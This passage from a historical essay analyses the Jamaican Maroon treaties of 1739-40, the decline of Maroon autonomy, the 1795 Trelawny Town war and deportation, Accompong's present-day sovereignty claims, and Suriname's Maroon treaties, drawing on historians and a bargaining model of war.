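| Subject | Leeward terms | Windward terms |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Article 2 grants it | No article mentions it |
| Land | 1,500 acres for ever | "A certain quantity", with no figure |
| Sugar | Not on the list of crops | Only as feed for hogs |
| Selling produce | Licence from a magistrate | Ticket from a white resident of the town |
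| Disputed hogs | Equal shares | All to the colony's hunters |
| White residents | Two | Four |
| Capital trials | As for other free black people | As for "other negroes" |

Article 6 also placed Quao and his people "in subjection to" the governor. Cudjoe's treaty contains no statement that explicit. It says that recent runaways who chose to stay would live in subjection to Cudjoe and in friendship with the British. But Quao's treaty, unlike Cudjoe's, promised that the governor would send white men to help him if he met more rebels than he could fight.

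Sivapragasam thinks the colony could demand more from Quao because it had already made peace with Cudjoe. Article 6 of Cudjoe's treaty obliged him to fight any rebels who refused terms, so by summer Quao's Windward Maroons might have had to fight the Leeward Maroons as well as the colony. War had become worse for them, so by Fearon's reasoning they had to accept less to avoid it.

The Assembly said in April 1740 that Quao also had to return everyone who had joined him in the past three years, whereas Cudjoe could keep all those who wanted to stay. This would be the largest difference between the treaties. But the articles that the National Library prints contain no such rule, and require Quao to return only people who ran away after the date of the agreement. Either the parties made a separate arrangement, or the Assembly described stricter terms than its officers had agreed to.

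Nanny did not sign Quao's treaty. Philip Thicknesse, a militiaman who was present when Quao made peace, wrote that an obeah woman, or spiritual adviser, had opposed an earlier offer and wanted the messenger's head cut off. Sivapragasam takes this woman to be Nanny. But in 1740 Nanny accepted a grant of 500 acres for herself and the people living with her. It required her to keep five white men on the land and to be ready to serve in any rebellion or invasion. These duties were much like Quao's, and the National Library calls the grant a treaty of her own.

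### Why the colony could rely on the peace

Before 1739, each person who escaped to the Maroons gave them another fighter and left a planter with one fewer worker. If the Maroons had kept taking in escapees under the treaty, the commitment problem would have remained, and the colony would have had good reason to attack before the Maroons grew too strong.

Article 9 limited the community's growth directly by stopping recruitment. The community could still grow through births, but that takes decades, and in 1740 there were only slightly more than 600 Maroons in all the towns that had made peace. The fixed grant of land and the rule about living inside Trelawny Town also limited growth, but less effectively. Cudjoe's colleague Accompong already had his own town, which the treaty left out and the colony did not recognise until 1756, and other Leeward Maroons later settled elsewhere without trouble.

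A ban on recruits would have had little effect if the colony could not check it. Cudjoe could have promised to turn runaways away and secretly kept them, and nobody outside the Cockpit Country would have known. With two white men living in the town, he would have had to hide newcomers from them every day. The market licences and yearly visits gave officials more chances to notice anything wrong. The roads let the governor act on what he learned, since soldiers could now reach the town without passing through repeated ambushes.

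The duty to hunt runaways also made it harder for the Maroons to go back to war. They had depended on friends on the plantations for food, news and recruits. A field hand whose brother they had sold back to his owner was unlikely to warn them about a patrol. Every captive they returned reduced the help they could expect if the peace broke down. The colony could see this, which made the Maroons' promise to keep the peace more believable than Cudjoe's word alone.

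The colony did not get complete security. The governor had heard before the eastern treaty that there were about 490 Windward Maroons, but the returns of 1740 list just over 300. Sivapragasam suggests that nearly 200 people may have stayed in the mountains, outside any agreement. The estimate of 490 may have been wrong, but Trelawny admitted that some small bands were still at large.

The Maroons had much weaker protection against the colony. Under the treaty, Cudjoe could punish a governor who broke his word only by going back to war, and the roads he had agreed to build would make that war harder to win. In the worked example of the valley, the community had a reason to fight before the government finished its new roads, but Cudjoe had promised to build such roads himself.

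Perhaps he had no better choice, given the hunger. But he kept some security. None of the fifteen articles required his people to hand over their guns, and Articles 6 and 7 assumed that they would keep them. They still knew the ground better than anyone else. The colony also now wanted their help against rebels, which it would lose by attacking them. How much this protected them depended on how often the colony needed their help and how well they provided it.

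### What the peace saved

On the earlier estimate, suppressing the Maroons cost about £6,000 a year over forty years. Sivapragasam gives no figures for the cost of peace in 1739 to compare with this, but he gives several from the 1750s onwards, when the colony was paying more for its Maroon allies than it had at first.

The largest expense was the pay of the white officials in the Maroon towns. In the 1770s the official in charge of Trelawny Town received £300 a year, and those in the other four towns generally received £200 each, for a total of £1,100. The Assembly usually set aside another £500 a year for Maroon parties to hunt runaways. Rewards for a hypothetical 100 captives a year, at the 1760s rate of £3 each, would add only £300.

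For the land, suppose the towns received 4,000 acres in total, slightly more than the recorded grants add up to. In 1770 the Assembly paid a planter £412 for 206 acres at one of the towns, or £2 an acre. At that price, 4,000 acres would cost £8,000, or £200 a year over forty years. This probably overstates the cost, since much of the land was wild and no planter had dared to settle near it.

The total is £2,100 a year (£1,100 + £500 + £300 + £200), about a third of the cost of war. Each town also had a junior white official, whose pay I have left out. If the juniors had earned as much as their superiors, the total would be £3,200, still little more than half the cost of war.

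The comparison rests on some large assumptions. It treats all these sums as the same currency, although the estimate for suppression does not specify one, and ignores changes in prices between the 1700s and the 1770s. It spreads the cost of the war evenly, but the fighting grew worse in the 1730s, so the real saving in 1739 may have been larger. It also assumes that without a treaty the war would have continued at the same cost with no victory, and that the treaty ended all of this spending. The treaty certainly did not end all of it, because the colony still had to pay for troops and militia. But on these figures peace was cheaper as long as it cut military spending by more than about 35 per cent.

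The colony could probably have afforded to keep fighting. Sivapragasam reports that Jamaica's yearly exports quadrupled in value between 1740 and 1776, to £2.4 million. That implies exports of about £600,000 in 1740, so £6,000 was only 1 per cent of that. I suspect the planters cared more about the land than the military bill. Long dated the colony's prosperity from the treaties, after which planters moved into districts that the Maroons had kept them out of. Other things also helped the sugar trade, so the treaties did not cause all of the growth. But even a small part of the extra £1.8 million a year would far exceed what the Assembly saved on soldiers.

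The treaties harmed the people still enslaved, who lost a refuge. Planters could also put more enslaved people to work on the newly safe land.

### A sacred charter or an act of submission

The anthropologist Barbara Kopytoff argued that for the Maroons the treaty became a sacred charter. Zips, who draws on Kopytoff's work and his own research in Accompong, explains that a ritual mattered much more to them than the signatures. In Maroon tradition, the two sides drew blood from black and white men, mixed it with rum in a calabash and drank it. This made the peace an oath between equals. Only those who swore it could change it, and they are dead, so it binds every later generation. The Maroons could therefore ignore a colonial law of 1842 that claimed to repeal the treaty.

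*Different Peoples, different Modes*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, cites a similar argument by another anthropologist, Kenneth Bilby, that the British agreed to a written document while the Maroons agreed to a sacred oath.

The British saw the peace as submission. Trelawny's notes on the negotiations refer to "Cudjoe's proposal of Submission", although Cudjoe was then refusing the governor's terms. The Jamaica Observer column *The colonel is mistaken* (2022) finds the same idea in the treaty's preamble. It compares the treaty to one between a lord and a vassal, which opens by stating the lord's titles and the relationship between the two. Ptak, in *Jamaican Maroons in the Eighteenth Century*, cites the legal scholar Stephen Vasciannie for the view that the Maroons gained specific rights, but neither sovereignty nor independence.

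I think Vasciannie's reading of the articles is right, because a sovereign people would not normally let a foreign governor choose its leaders or try its murderers. Still, the British text describes a state of war and a "treaty of peace and friendship", so it does not present Cudjoe simply as a subject who has returned to obedience.

The two readings of the treaty probably made agreement easier, because neither side had to persuade the other of its own. Trelawny could tell London that the rebels had submitted, and Cudjoe could tell his people that the British had sworn an oath to them as equals. But each side would later judge the other's conduct by its own reading.

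According to the Jamaica Observer's *Law and the Maroon State*, Maroon oral tradition puts the land grant at 15,000 acres, not the 1,500 in the written treaty, and disputes the requirement to return people who had recently escaped. Cudjoe signed with an X, so he probably had to rely on someone else to tell him what the document contained, and the British could have misled him. Deception is a less likely explanation for the promise to fight other rebels, because Trelawny noted before the signing that Cudjoe's people had offered to do so.

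## How long did peace with the Jamaican Maroons last?

Peace lasted 56 years at Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's community. It ended in a war, after which the colony deported nearly everyone who lived there. The other four Maroon towns stayed out of that war or helped the government win it, and all four still exist. The towns lived under broadly similar treaties, so the treaties alone cannot explain why only Trelawny Town fought the colony again.

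### How white officials took over the towns

The treaties placed a few white men in the Maroon towns to keep up friendly relations. A London pamphlet of about 1740 said that the Maroons would stay under the command of their own head captain. But according to Sivapragasam, the white residents, later called superintendents, came to run the towns within about a generation.

Colonial officials left Cudjoe largely alone. In 1742 some of his people joined a slave revolt on a planter's estate. Cudjoe and Accompong armed the Maroons they trusted, put down the revolt and handed their prisoners to the colony. When the colony spared two of the captured Maroons and sent them home, Cudjoe hanged them. The treaty had reserved death sentences for colonial courts, but the government apparently took no action.

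Quao was easier to displace. His treaty named four men to succeed him, but by about 1746 Edward Crawford, who was not one of them, was running Quao's town. Crawford was a Maroon whom the colony preferred. In 1754 Quao's supporters murdered him, burnt much of Crawford's Town and seized three white residents. The governor sent a Lieutenant Ross, who had once lived there, to make peace. Quao's supporters turned him away, so he attacked with a force that included 23 Maroons from the town and others from neighbouring towns. Ross's men captured Quao and beheaded three of his officers, but the governor did not execute or deport anyone afterwards. The Assembly then passed a law that put one white superintendent in charge of each town.

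Cudjoe died in 1764. Accompong took up Cudjoe's badge of office, as Article 15 of the treaty entitled him to do, but Governor Elletson had the superintendent take it back and give it to a Maroon called Lewis. Three of Cudjoe's four named successors were apparently still alive, so the governor had broken the treaty. Accompong's only real remedy was war, which he did not think the badge justified.

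Pay probably did more than force to shift authority from Maroon officers to the superintendents. Superintendents handed out wages for fighting rebels and hunting runaways, and issued the tickets that Maroons needed to sell their crops at market. A Maroon captain had nothing comparable to offer a young man who wanted an income. By 1796 Scott's Hall, the smallest town, had no Maroon officer. Moore Town, which Nanny had led, no longer had any women among its leaders. The superintendents' pay rose with their importance. One at Crawford's Town earned £25 a year in the early 1750s, and his counterpart at Trelawny Town earned twelve times that in the 1770s.

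The colony still took care not to provoke the towns. In 1774 Sam Grant, a Charles Town Maroon hunting runaways, shot and killed a white ship's captain during an altercation, then fled to the eastern Maroons. An admiral sent ships to Port Antonio in case the Maroons revolted, and the superintendent-general persuaded them to give Grant up. A court in Spanish Town then acquitted him, to the planters' surprise, and he later became the senior officer of Charles Town. Sivapragasam suspects the court wanted to keep the peace, since a slave or a free man of colour who had killed a white man could hardly have expected an acquittal.

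Another historian, Helen McKee, has argued that planters kept negotiating with strong Maroon leaders throughout these decades. Sivapragasam thinks this overlooks how far those leaders had become the superintendents' deputies. His evidence on who appointed whom is hard to dismiss, but Grant's acquittal suggests that McKee is partly right too, since a superintendent who chose a town's captain could still have good reason to fear its people.

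### Tacky's Revolt

In 1760 a man called Tacky led more than a thousand slaves in revolt. About 60 white people and hundreds of black people died, and the colony executed or deported hundreds more. Sivapragasam calls it arguably the most serious slave revolt in the British West Indies in the eighteenth century. It was the best opportunity the Maroons would get to help overthrow the planters, if they had wanted to.

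The Maroons fought for the planters after the planters paid them. The Scott's Hall Maroons arrived first and refused to advance until they received the money the colony owed them for catching runaways. Historians have usually treated pay as a complaint of the eastern Maroons, but Sivapragasam found a militia captain's letters describing the Leeward Maroons as mutinous over money too. They wanted higher wages than the armed slaves serving beside them. Once paid, the Maroons were effective. Lieutenant Davy of Scott's Hall chased Tacky through the woods and shot him dead while both men were running at full speed.

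The planter Bryan Edwards later told Parliament that the Maroons had been cowards who threw themselves flat on the ground when the shooting began, and who cut the ears off men already dead to claim the reward. But lying down under fire is sensible in forest warfare. Edwards had been a teenager in 1760, and he was speaking 36 years later, against abolitionists, when he had strong reason to portray the Maroons as savages. His story about the ears is harder to dismiss, because the colony did pay a reward for each pair.

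Colonists still distrusted the Maroons after the Maroons had fought for the colony. In 1766 slave informers told the Assembly that Maroons had agreed with a group of conspirators to divide up the island, and would take the woods as their share because the hunting was better. The planter Edward Long thought the story too improbable to believe, but other planters kept repeating similar ones, and in 1792 a governor was still writing to London with his doubts about the Maroons. The Assembly took until the 1780s to finish paying for the campaign of 1760.

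### How well the Maroons caught runaways

Many historians have written that the treaties closed Jamaica's mountains to runaways. Sivapragasam thinks this gives the Maroons too much credit as hunters. He finds only a few cases of Maroons catching runaways before 1760, when individual planters had to pay the rewards and often paid late. Planters also complained that hunters killed people they could have taken alive. To discourage this, the Assembly offered mile-money, a shilling for each of the first five miles that hunters brought a living captive and sixpence for each mile after that. A captive from 25 miles away would earn them 15 shillings, on top of the usual reward of 40 to 50.

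After Tacky's Revolt the colony made parish gaolers responsible for paying the Maroons, and in the 1770s the Assembly took over the payments. Maroons hunted more, and the debts owed to them grew with the number of captives, often to over £1,000. In 1785 the superintendent of Scott's Hall reported that his Maroons refused to pursue anyone until they received cash for their previous expedition.

Nobody compiled statistics of captures in these decades. The £500 that the Assembly usually budgeted each year would have paid rewards for at most about 170 runaways, at £3 each. By the 1830s planters listed about 1 per cent of their slaves, or some 3,000 people, as long-term runaways. The gap is very wide, although the two figures come from different periods and planters may have paid for other captures privately.

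Runaways also kept forming new communities. One group, under a man called Ancoma, raided plantations in the east in the 1750s. Two women he had captured, one of them a Charles Town Maroon, killed him in 1759, but three years later planters in the same district were still complaining about runaways. Jack Mansong, or Three-Fingered Jack, became famous through the London stage as a lone bandit, but the Assembly's journals show that he led a gang. The colony offered £5 for each of its men and a much larger reward for Jack. A party from Scott's Hall killed him in 1781 and waited two years for the money. An accomplice called Dagger stayed free for about a decade, until the militia found him hiding in Kingston.

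Sivapragasam concludes that "collaborators" is too simple a label for the Maroons. They worked slowly for the colony, and only while it paid them. Their towns also did not act together, as Quao's defeat by other Maroons had shown. The argument is persuasive about how the Maroons hunted runaways, but the survival of some gangs does not show how many people never ran because they expected Maroons to come after them. None of these gangs won a treaty, and planters did move into districts they had once avoided.

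### Why Trelawny Town went to war

Peace had made the land around the Maroon towns safe to farm, so planters and Maroons were soon arguing over boundaries. In four of the towns, the Assembly usually settled these disputes by buying the land and giving it to the Maroons. It granted Accompong Town 1,000 acres in 1756 and bought it another 59 two years later. In 1784 it paid £500 to a planter whose 376 acres lay inside the town's boundary. When Moore Town's Maroons obstructed surveyors in 1781, the Assembly found that it had given them only half the 1,000 acres it had promised, and bought land to make up the difference.

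Trelawny Town's requests failed. By 1795 it had about 640 people, counting both those the colony later deported and those who stayed, and still had only the 1,500 acres granted in 1739. That was less than two and a half acres each, about half of what the original grant had allowed. Land was also becoming more valuable. Britain's sugar colonies doubled their output in the 1790s, while a slave revolution was devastating their rival Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and planters were setting up new estates next to the Maroon towns. Buying them off would probably have cost the Assembly more than it had at Accompong.

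In July 1795 a court in Montego Bay convicted two Trelawny Town Maroons of stealing pigs and sentenced them to a flogging. By the usual account, the slave who whipped them was a runaway whom the Maroons had caught and handed over. Other prisoners jeered during the whipping. The treaty let colonial officials make the final decision in disputes between Maroons and colonists, so the Maroons had a weak legal case against the sentence. But the court had chosen a slave to punish them, after they had spent half a century catching runaways on the understanding that Maroons were a different kind of people from slaves.

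Six of the town's leaders went to present their grievances, and the British took them prisoner. The new governor, the Earl of Balcarres, believed that French agents had spread revolutionary ideas among the Maroons and that Jamaica might have a revolution like Saint-Domingue's. He ordered Trelawny Town's fighting men to submit within days, and when most of them did not, he attacked. Fighting began in mid-August.

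Historians disagree about who caused the war. The Soviet historian Abram Dridzo suspected that western planters had provoked it. Sivapragasam finds no evidence for this, and Balcarres ignored local planters' advice when he chose to fight, which suggests they hadn't planned the war. Mavis Campbell blames the clumsiness of Balcarres and of Thomas Craskell, the town's inexperienced superintendent. Michael Craton emphasizes Balcarres's panic about Saint-Domingue, and McKee thinks the Maroons put good relations at risk by demanding more land. Sivapragasam considers the colony's refusal to grant that land the main cause.

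Land is the best explanation of why the war broke out at Trelawny Town and nowhere else, but it explains the date poorly. The town had tried and failed to get land for decades without fighting over it. In 1795 Jamaica got a new governor, Balcarres, who feared a revolution more than his predecessor had. He could not check whether a complaint about a flogging and some fields concealed a larger plan, which is Fearon's problem of private information about aims. But he also did not listen to people who could have told him more about the Maroons.

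### The war and the broken promise

Balcarres had about 5,000 soldiers and militiamen. He faced perhaps 150 Maroon fighters and some 350 runaways who had joined them. Runaways, whom Trelawny Town had promised to hunt, may therefore have made up most of its army. In the first two weeks the Maroons killed 65 soldiers, with no reported deaths of their own. Colonel William Fitch ignored his trackers from Accompong Town and marched into an ambush that killed 18 men, including two of the trackers. Fitch was also killed in an ambush.

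His successor, General George Walpole, stopped chasing the Maroons and began destroying their food supplies. When the dry season came, they also ran short of water and ammunition. Balcarres then imported about a hundred bloodhounds from Cuba, with their handlers. The dogs could follow people along paths that no soldier knew, which threatened the advantage that had protected Maroons in the Cockpit Country for a century. In December the Maroon leaders, who had won most of the skirmishes, agreed to surrender. They insisted on one condition, that the colony would not deport them, and Walpole gave them his word.

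Under the agreement, the Maroons had to beg the king's forgiveness on their knees, return the runaways who had joined them and move to another part of Jamaica. Balcarres ratified it but gave them only three days, until 1 January 1796, to surrender. Most arrived by mid-March. Balcarres declared that they had broken the terms, and he deported them.

The governor's defence had some basis. The Maroons had missed the deadline by about ten weeks, and only around half of the runaways came in with them. But three days was very little time to gather people scattered through the Cockpit Country, and the last leaders who had come in to talk had been taken prisoner. Walpole, who had made the promise, resigned his commission in disgust and later protested in the House of Commons. Henry Dundas, the secretary of war in London, supported Balcarres.

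The deadline looks like a pretext. Balcarres had just seen a few hundred Maroons tie down an army, and he did not want to resettle them elsewhere on the island, where they might do it again. Before they surrendered, he needed Walpole's promise to end the war. By March they were in custody without their guns, and he risked little by breaking the promise. This is an almost pure commitment problem. Walpole may have been sincere, but he had no power to make the governor keep the promise.

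The colony shipped about 581 people to Nova Scotia, while 58 stayed in Jamaica. Seventeen died on the voyage and 19 more in the first winter. The survivors disliked Canada and asked to leave, and in 1800 the British government moved them to Freetown in Sierra Leone. After slavery ended in Jamaica, scores of them returned as labourers and settled at Flagstaff, near their old town. One was Peter Campbell, whose flogging had helped start the war.

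### The towns that kept their land

The eastern towns stayed neutral, while Accompong Town fought for the government. When Accompong's superintendent sent an officer, Captain Chambers, to persuade Trelawny Town to surrender, one of the Trelawny leaders shot Chambers and cut off his head.

According to Maroon tradition and the early historian Robert Dallas, the two western towns had fallen out over which of them should keep the written copy of the treaty. Campbell thinks this too trivial and traces the hostility to the revolt against Cudjoe in 1742, but Sivapragasam finds no evidence for that link and thinks the Accompong Maroons wanted soldiers' wages and Trelawny Town's land. These explanations may be compatible, because a treasured document could easily have become part of a quarrel over land. Accompong's people also had something to lose, since the Assembly had been buying them land for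 forty years.

Sivapragasam's figures show how the eastern towns grew under the peace.

| Town | 1740 | 1770 | 1797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford's Town (abandoned after 1754) | 233 | – | – |
| Charles Town | – | 226 | 289 |
| Moore Town | 70 | 136 | 245 |
| Scott's Hall | – | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 303 | 404 | 579 |

The Maroon population almost doubled in 57 years, without the steady arrival of runaways that had built the original communities. It kept growing in the nineteenth century, when disease was killing many other Jamaicans.

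Before 1795 the Assembly had bought land to keep these towns quiet. After the war the colony began to side with planters in disputes over Maroon land, even though these towns had stayed loyal. They had less to bargain with because Trelawny Town, the largest of the five, was gone, and they had shown that they would not fight on its side.

### Accompong's claim to sovereignty

Jamaica became independent in 1962, so the Maroons' dispute is now with a government whose citizens mostly descend from slaves. Richard Currie, the chief of Accompong, says his community is a sovereign state. Prime Minister Andrew Holness answered in January 2022 that "not one inch of Jamaica" would come under any other sovereign, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *Currie hits back, touts Maroon sovereignty* (2022) reported.

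That May the Accompong Maroons sued the government, asking the Supreme Court to declare their right to ancestral lands in the Cockpit Country under the treaty (Radio Jamaica News, *Accompong Maroons file lawsuit against gov't regarding Cockpit Country*). Mundle (2022) reported that they also asked for a halt to mining and new leases there, and that government lawyers applied to have the claim struck out. Currie complained to IRIE FM (2023) that the hearing had been postponed several times.

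Vasciannie (2025), in *Assessing Accompong assertions*, writes that the best case for sovereignty rests on the treaty, the right of peoples to self-determination, and the Maroons' status as an indigenous people, but he rejects all three arguments. He reads the treaty as granting specific rights but not sovereignty. The 1960 United Nations resolution that declares a right to self-determination also forbids using that right to break up an existing state. Vasciannie doubts that the Maroons are indigenous, and adds that even if they are, the same prohibition would apply.

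His argument about the treaty is the strongest, because the rule against breaking up states helps him only if Accompong already belongs to Jamaica, which Currie disputes.

A claim to own land is more modest than a claim to be a state, and could succeed even if that claim failed. But the treaty's 1,500 acres lay around Trelawny Town, Accompong's separate 1,000 acres came from the Assembly in 1756, and neither grant comes close to covering the Cockpit Country. McDonald (2026), in *Maroons, minerals and Jamaica’s ‘symbolic nationalism’*, thinks the land question would be far less urgent without the search for gold, bauxite and lithium.

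Both sides also argue about sovereignty through everyday matters. After Hurricane Melissa damaged Accompong in 2025, Currie turned down the army's help with rebuilding, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Maroon community rejects gov’t offer for JDF support in rebuilding efforts* (2025). A month later, Prime Minister Holness told the crowd at the town's treaty celebration that they were part of Jamaica's sovereignty. He admitted that the state had neglected them for decades and promised to repair their roofs, water supply and playing field (Holness, *Accompong Town Maroon Anniversary Celebration*, 2026).

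Not every Maroon shares Currie's position. In May 2026 Merdie Rowe, who wanted to run for chief of Accompong, asked Jamaica's Supreme Court in Kingston to stop the town's election and prevent Currie from acting as leader. IRIE FM's *Accompong Electoral Committee says man who sought injunction from court not qualified* (2026) reported that the judge suspended the vote until a hearing on 10 June and that the town's electoral committee condemned Rowe for going to court.

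## How did other slaveholding powers answer Maroons?

Jamaica's government fought its Maroons, made peace with them and later deported the largest community. Other slaveholding governments could also try to destroy a community, sign a treaty with it, contain it behind a line of soldiers, divide it from other fugitives, or prolong talks until help arrived. Most governments combined these methods, and the Dutch in Suriname used nearly all of them, sometimes in the same decade.

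### Suriname's failed peace of 1749

Suriname made peace with fugitives before Jamaica did. According to *From Isolation Towards Integration* (de Groot 1977), its governor came to terms with a few hundred Maroons on the Coppename river in 1684, and the colony heard nothing more of them. But other groups kept growing. By 1749 Governor Mauricius, who already thought military expeditions did more harm than good, was also complaining about their cost. Each expedition cost over 100,000 guilders, and the Maroons recovered within a few years, sometimes within one. He pointed to Jamaica's treaties of 1739 as an alternative.

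Mauricius wanted to send one enormous expedition first, so that the colony could negotiate from strength. The colony would then please the Maroons who had made peace, hunt the rest without quarter and, if possible, "sow dissension among them". His plan therefore combined treaties with division from the start.

About 1,000 soldiers marched against the Saamaka, whom older sources call Saramaka, and destroyed three villages and their fields. They then opened talks with a chief called Adu, who had about 1,600 people. The two sides agreed on terms based on Jamaica's, and the commander left after promising to send presents to confirm the peace.

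The colony's Political Council had opposed the peace and now objected to the cost of delivering the presents. The original plan was to send Louis Nepveu, who spoke the plantation language well, with thirty soldiers, but the Council sent one of its own members, Picolet, with a few other white men and twenty carriers. A discontented chief called Zam-Zam attacked and killed them all. In *The Saramaka Peace Treaty in Sranan*, Arends and van den Berg mention only three dead, but a later treaty used that number for the white men, so their count may leave out the carriers.

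Adu waited for presents that never came. Zam-Zam had destroyed the convoy carrying them, but Adu had no way to know that the governor had sent it. Delivery of the presents was the first promise he could check. He heard rumours of political quarrels in Paramaribo, the capital, decided that the peace was a trick, and went back to war. The Council had saved the cost of an escort, but the colony did not get peace with the Saamaka until 1762.

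Neither side in 1749 was a single actor like those in Fearon's model, because Mauricius could not make his Council pay for the peace and Adu could not make Zam-Zam respect it.

### The treaties of 1760, 1762 and 1767

The next offer came from the Ndyuka, or Djuka, who lived in the forest east of the Saamaka. In 1757 slaves on a timber plantation refused to move to a different kind of plantation and escaped to join them. Ndyuka raiders began leaving letters at the plantations they attacked. In the letters, signed by a man called Boston, they said they were ready to make peace.

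Governor Crommelin tested the offer in stages. In 1758 he sent two trusted slaves to find out whether it was sincere, and then two white envoys with gifts and a draft treaty. The Ndyuka received the envoys solemnly, reproached them for the planters' behaviour, and complained that the gifts included no gunpowder. The envoys returned in 1759 and agreed a one-year truce. In October 1760 a delegation with 206 soldiers concluded the peace. By then each side had seen the other keep several smaller promises, an opportunity Adu never had.

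Like Jamaica's Maroons, the Ndyuka of Suriname had to return later runaways, fight for the colony and leave death sentences to its courts. But the colony gave them no fixed acreage. They could keep their villages and all the adjoining land they needed, as long as they stayed at least two days' or ten hours' travel from any plantation. They could bring goods to market in groups of no more than ten or twelve.

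The Ndyuka also had to send twelve sons of chiefs or other leading men to live in Paramaribo, though they could replace them each year. In return, the colony stationed a sergeant and two ordinary soldiers in the paramount chief's village. Each side now held some of the other's people, but the Ndyuka had much more to lose.

The colony agreed to pay between 10 and 50 guilders for each runaway. One old-style expedition cost as much as 2,000 captures at the highest rate. This comparison leaves out the cost of the presents and of the soldiers who still guarded the colony, but it shows why a governor might prefer paying Maroons to fighting them.

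Wíi, a Saamaka living among the Ndyuka, suggested that his own people make a similar peace, and they did so in September 1762. Arends and van den Berg publish the treaty in the Sranan (plantation creole) version that Nepveu probably wrote and read aloud. It records the Saamaka's answer to each clause, so it shows unusually directly what they thought they were agreeing to, even though a colonial official wrote the answers down.

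The Saamaka accepted the main duties almost without argument and bargained over practical details. The colony wanted Maroon visitors off the streets of Paramaribo after eight in the evening, in case white people mistook them for slaves. The Saamaka asked for a badge to wear at night. They also asked the colony to deliver the presents a little farther upriver. When the white negotiators offered something other than gunpowder, the Saamaka insisted on powder, because they wanted to hunt and to fire salutes for their dead.

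The colony also asked for four children of village captains as a guarantee. The Saamaka offered four other people until the children could come, and promised to exchange them for the children when collecting the next presents. This arrangement gave the colony a reason to deliver the presents this time.

The treaty required the Saamaka to return even runaways who said a master had harmed them, because only the governor and the court could judge such complaints. It also adopted Mauricius's policy of dividing the Maroons. The Saamaka promised never to join the Ndyuka against the colony, and to fight the Ndyuka if they broke their own treaty.

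Even stranger, the clause about the murdered envoys required the Saamaka to hand over the killers or, if they could not, to keep them as slaves in their own villages. The peace terms could therefore require people who had escaped slavery to become slaveholders.

Zam-Zam then interfered with the distribution of the new presents, and another chief, Musinga, lost out. Musinga partly blamed the whites. He attacked several plantations, carried off 150 slaves and drove back a patrol, then made a separate peace in 1767. His people became the Matawai. Pakosie (1996), in *Maroon Leadership and the Surinamese State (1760-1990)*, estimates that they numbered about 300, against 2,500 to 3,000 each for the Ndyuka and the Saamaka. Even a small group could win a treaty if it did enough damage and the government was willing to settle.

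### The quarrel over presents

The colony sent regular shipments of guns, gunpowder, iron tools, cloth and other goods that the Maroons could not make themselves. De Groot explains that the government regarded these presents as a special favour, while the Maroons regarded them as part of the treaty. The government could therefore believe it was free to stop the shipments whenever it liked, even though the Maroons would see a missing shipment as a breach of the peace.

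Pakosie, a Ndyuka historian, writes that Maroon leaders saw the goods as tribute, but he also thinks the treaties made them vassals. Both can be true, because the planters were paying people they feared, and those people came to depend on the payments. Trade strengthened this dependence, and the Maroons could no longer retreat deeper into the forest without giving up goods they needed.

The colony still had little control in the villages. Sergeant Frick, its first official among the Ndyuka, wrote in 1762 that runaways were armed and hard to hold, and he asked for handcuffs. He complained that he had no clothes, powder or shot, and could not believe that his superiors meant to let him "go to the dogs". The Ndyuka eventually stopped him from sending their complaints to Paramaribo because his letters achieved nothing. They once imprisoned him and his two soldiers and took their belongings.

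Although the treaties were similar, Frick never gained the power of Jamaica's superintendents, probably because he was much farther from help and did not control the money or decide when the goods arrived.

The Ndyuka and the other treaty Maroons surrendered some runaways, slowly and with much resistance. The Ndyuka also kept secret ties with Maroons who had not made peace. In 1805 the Ndyuka sheltered black soldiers who had mutinied against the colony, and settled them where they could guard the river approach to the main Ndyuka villages.

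### Containment, division and the war against Boni

People kept running away after the treaties because the plantations remained as brutal as before. New communities formed in the marshes along the Cottica and Commewijne rivers, close to the estates. Their best-known leader was Boni, whose followers came to be called the Boni or Aluku.

Boni wanted a treaty, but the colony's owners thought further talks would make them look weak. His group had only about 200 people at first, and the larger groups had already promised to help against rebels. The government had less to fear from refusing Boni than from refusing the Ndyuka a few years earlier. It may also have worried that every new treaty would encourage more people to escape.

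The small group was very expensive to fight. Historians date the start of the war anywhere from 1765 to 1771, depending on which attacks they count. According to Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the attack on the village of Buku*, a patrol discovered Boni's fortified village, Buku, in September 1771, but the colony needed a year to capture it. Swamp surrounded the fort, and attackers finally reached it by a path just under the water.

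In 1772 Suriname's government bought slaves from planters to form a corps of about 300 men called the Black Chasseurs. Governor Jan Nepveu also asked the Netherlands for 1,200 soldiers, and 800 arrived in 1773.

Nepveu also tried to contain the Maroons with a line of military posts and a patrol road around the plantations. The line was almost 100 kilometres long, according to Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the Cordon of Defence*, and one section required 265 men. The colony completed it in 1776, the same year the army drove the Boni across the Marowijne river into French Guiana, so the finished line can have contributed little to that victory. Boni's fighters had also captured some of its posts.

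The Boni moved upriver and allied with the Ndyuka for a time. They attacked plantations again in the late 1780s, and colonial troops destroyed their new villages. The Ndyuka then turned against the Boni and killed their leader, Boni, in February 1793, although Pakosie dates the decisive Ndyuka victory to 1792.

The reasons for the attack are disputed. Pakosie blames the colonial government for setting the two peoples against each other, and thinks they would never have become enemies otherwise. De Groot agrees that the government did this, but adds that the Ndyuka feared losing their free route to the coast. Her account is more convincing because the river gave the Ndyuka access to trade, so they had their own reason to fear losing it, and the colony could exploit that fear.

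The Aluku survived as a community after the Dutch and the Ndyuka defeated them. They lived under Ndyuka supervision until 1860, and their descendants now number more than 11,000, mostly in French Guiana.

### What became of Suriname's treaties

Both sides renewed the treaties between 1835 and 1838, when the colony still worried about attack. The Ndyuka contract of 1837 required every chief to report how many people he had and how many working and broken guns. The chiefs also had to report births and deaths to the government's representative at each full moon. They could choose a new paramount chief, but the government had to approve him.

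As the end of slavery approached, the colony began trying to bring the Maroons back as workers, after keeping them away from the plantations for most of a century. In 1856 it gave them complete freedom of movement, and it soon replaced the presents with salaries for paramount chiefs. The Maroons sold timber and carried freight along the rivers, but refused to work on the plantations. The Netherlands abolished slavery in 1863, which removed the main purpose of the colony's original bargain.

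*Global Incorporation and Cultural Survival* (St-Hilaire 2000) argues that Suriname's Maroons kept more autonomy than Jamaica's because the coastal economy was too weak to absorb them and because they and coastal society continued to distrust each other. The two countries' treaties with the Maroons were too alike to explain the difference. In Jamaica, other black farmers settled the land around the Maroon towns after emancipation, and the differences between the communities faded. St-Hilaire's explanation also fits what happened in Suriname after the Second World War, when the economy and government grew and Maroon autonomy shrank.

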